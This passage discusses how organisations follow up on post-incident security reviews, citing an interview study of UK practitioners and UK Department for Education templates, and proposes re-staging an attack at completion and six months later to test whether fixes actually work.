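For *I don't think we're there yet*, Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2024) interviewed 34 practitioners from organisations operating in the UK. Banks and other regulated firms often tracked follow-up actions through senior risk committees. In other organisations, the response team's responsibility often ended with the report, and each department managed its own actions. Interest faded once systems were running again. Few organisations checked whether a fix had worked, and one practitioner said people focused on deadlines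 instead of asking "have we actually fixed the problem?"

Organisations usually try to turn review findings into changes by giving each action an owner and a deadline. The UK Department for Education includes both in its review template for schools, along with an action tracker. These should help with tasks that people might forget, but they can't show that a completed task made any difference.

It remains unknown how much post-incident reviews reduce repeat failures, with or without AI in the SOC, because the evidence is limited. Pope and Sillito followed changes only until they entered the code and did not measure later incidents. Patterson and colleagues note that earlier research paid limited attention to whether lessons reduce future incidents.

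A single organisation can't easily tell whether a fix has worked by waiting for another attack. If attacks like the payroll one arrive once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance that a year will pass without one even if the fix did nothing. Staging the attack again is a better test. The team can do this when the owner marks the action complete, and again six months later, because Patterson's interviewees said that fixes lapsed as people returned to old habits. The second test should run at 02:14 on a weeknight, with the usual staff on shift and the usual number of alerts in the queue.
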